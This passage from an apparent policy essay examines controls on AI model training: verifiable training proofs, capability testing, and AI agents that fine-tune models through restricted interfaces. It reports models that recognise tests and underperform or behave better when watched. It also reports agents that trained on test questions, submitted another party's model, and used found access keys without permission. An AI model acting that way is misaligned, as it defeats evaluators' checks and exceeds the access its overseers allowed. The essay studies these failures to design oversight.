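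Cryptographers can remove much of the need for this trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but these proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiment would take half a year. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning with a small adapter as the natural place to start, because the large base model does not change.

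Even a perfect proof would only confirm that training used a particular file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verification means little without credible claims about where the data came from.

### Testing the trained model

Limits and records can fail, so the operator should also test the model before releasing it. Testing is the only check in the rewritten specification that measures capability directly.

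If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so, and the operator can refuse to release it. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20. At that rate, a user who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes.

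The model may also have an ability that the test does not reveal. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), four small base models averaged 1.5% on function calling, which means writing correctly formatted commands for other programs. Putting examples in the prompt raised this only to 1.7%. AI agents then fine-tuned the models for at most 10 hours on one GPU, and the average rose to 75.9% for the best agent. The computing cost was at most about $30 per model. In a release test, these base models would have appeared almost unable to use tools, but that result would have been obsolete after one night of further training.

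This is why the rewritten specification requires trial fine-tuning as part of the test. The operator has to try at least as hard as a determined user would, with similar data and tools, and may still miss a method that somebody discovers later. Fine-tuning matters less if users can never get the weights or train the model further.

Scores can also hide large differences between models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that most agent tests reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. In one set of tasks, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on the quantity the tests discarded. An operator that sets a release threshold should therefore record how well a model did as well as whether it passed.

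Recent models often recognise tests, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use or perform below its ability. Choi and colleagues note that developers can also hide a model's capabilities, which limits what an auditor can learn from questions alone. In the protocol from Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, and can then prove the model's score without revealing the weights. Committing to the weights first prevents the developer from training the model on the questions, but the model could still recognise the style of a test.

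### When an AI system fills in the form

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a declarative training interface with AI agents as its users. Four agents each tried to improve the same open-weight base model, which has 35 billion parameters. They could submit training examples and choose settings from an approved list, but could not submit training code. A fixed service then trained and tested each model, and the agents used the results to plan their next attempt.

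| Test | Base model | Worst agent's model | Best agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12% | 33% | 46% |
| Working in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 61% | 52% | 65% |

The agents made large gains despite the ban on code. The best result on software repair took about 10 hours and cost $196 in training fees. But the agents were unreliable. In 18 of the 23 searches that continued after their best attempt, the last attempt was worse than the best. Each score comes from a single run, and the agents chose their final models using the same tasks that produced the reported scores, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

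A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, also helped the agents by writing example solutions for the training data. Under the synthetic text rule in the rewritten specification, Opus's training compute would count toward every resulting model, and a low cap would rule them all out. Meng and colleagues also had an agent based on Kimi K2.6 try to improve Kimi K2.6, again with examples from Opus. The original model scored 33% on a harder software test, and none of the agent's versions scored above 22%. A weak base model is evidently much easier to improve than one its developers have already trained well.

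Agents with more freedom have improved quickly. Rank and colleagues let agents write their own code and find their own data, and in March 2026 the best one reached an average score of 23.2%. The developers' fine-tuned versions of the same models scored 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% and a team of specialized agents had reached 39.0%.

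A more structured interface can make an AI system better at training models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives an agent ready-made procedures for preparing data, training and evaluation. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, these procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%. They contain human expertise as well as structure, so a plain form might not help as much. Still, an operator should not assume that a restricted interface always produces weaker models.

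Industry already uses such agents. In *MLE Agents* (2026), agents ran 1,097 experiments on a large search system and kept 325 of the changes, while engineers set the objective and reviewed the final model. But work on a well-defined target is easier than research in general. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot.

Some of the freer agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had fine-tuned, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A form that accepts only known base models would stop agents from submitting someone else's fine-tuned model. Requiring approval for datasets could stop the other two violations, if the reviewer checks for test questions and asks where the data came from.

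Requiring a person to approve each dataset would also slow the agents down. The median search in *RSIBench-Data* took 6.5 hours and produced between four and five valid models. If each dataset took a day to approve, a search would last most of a week. That would leave time to test each model before the agent built on the results. A dataset can be small enough for a person to read, and one of those selected contained 50 conversations, but reading the examples would still not be enough to tell what the model will learn.

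An operator could go further and restrict the AI system to selecting from existing data. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave agents a fixed pool of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. The agents could pick 10,000 examples, and a program checked each selection for test questions before training. Training on the whole pool raised the model's average score from 28.8 to 37.1. The best agent's selections achieved 59% of that gain on average, compared with 37% for random selections.

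Any sample of the pool would thus have produced more than half of what the agent achieved. Whoever decides what goes into a narrow pool keeps much of the control over what the model can learn. With the 15 trillion tokens of specification B, however, an AI system that can only select data still has material for almost any skill.
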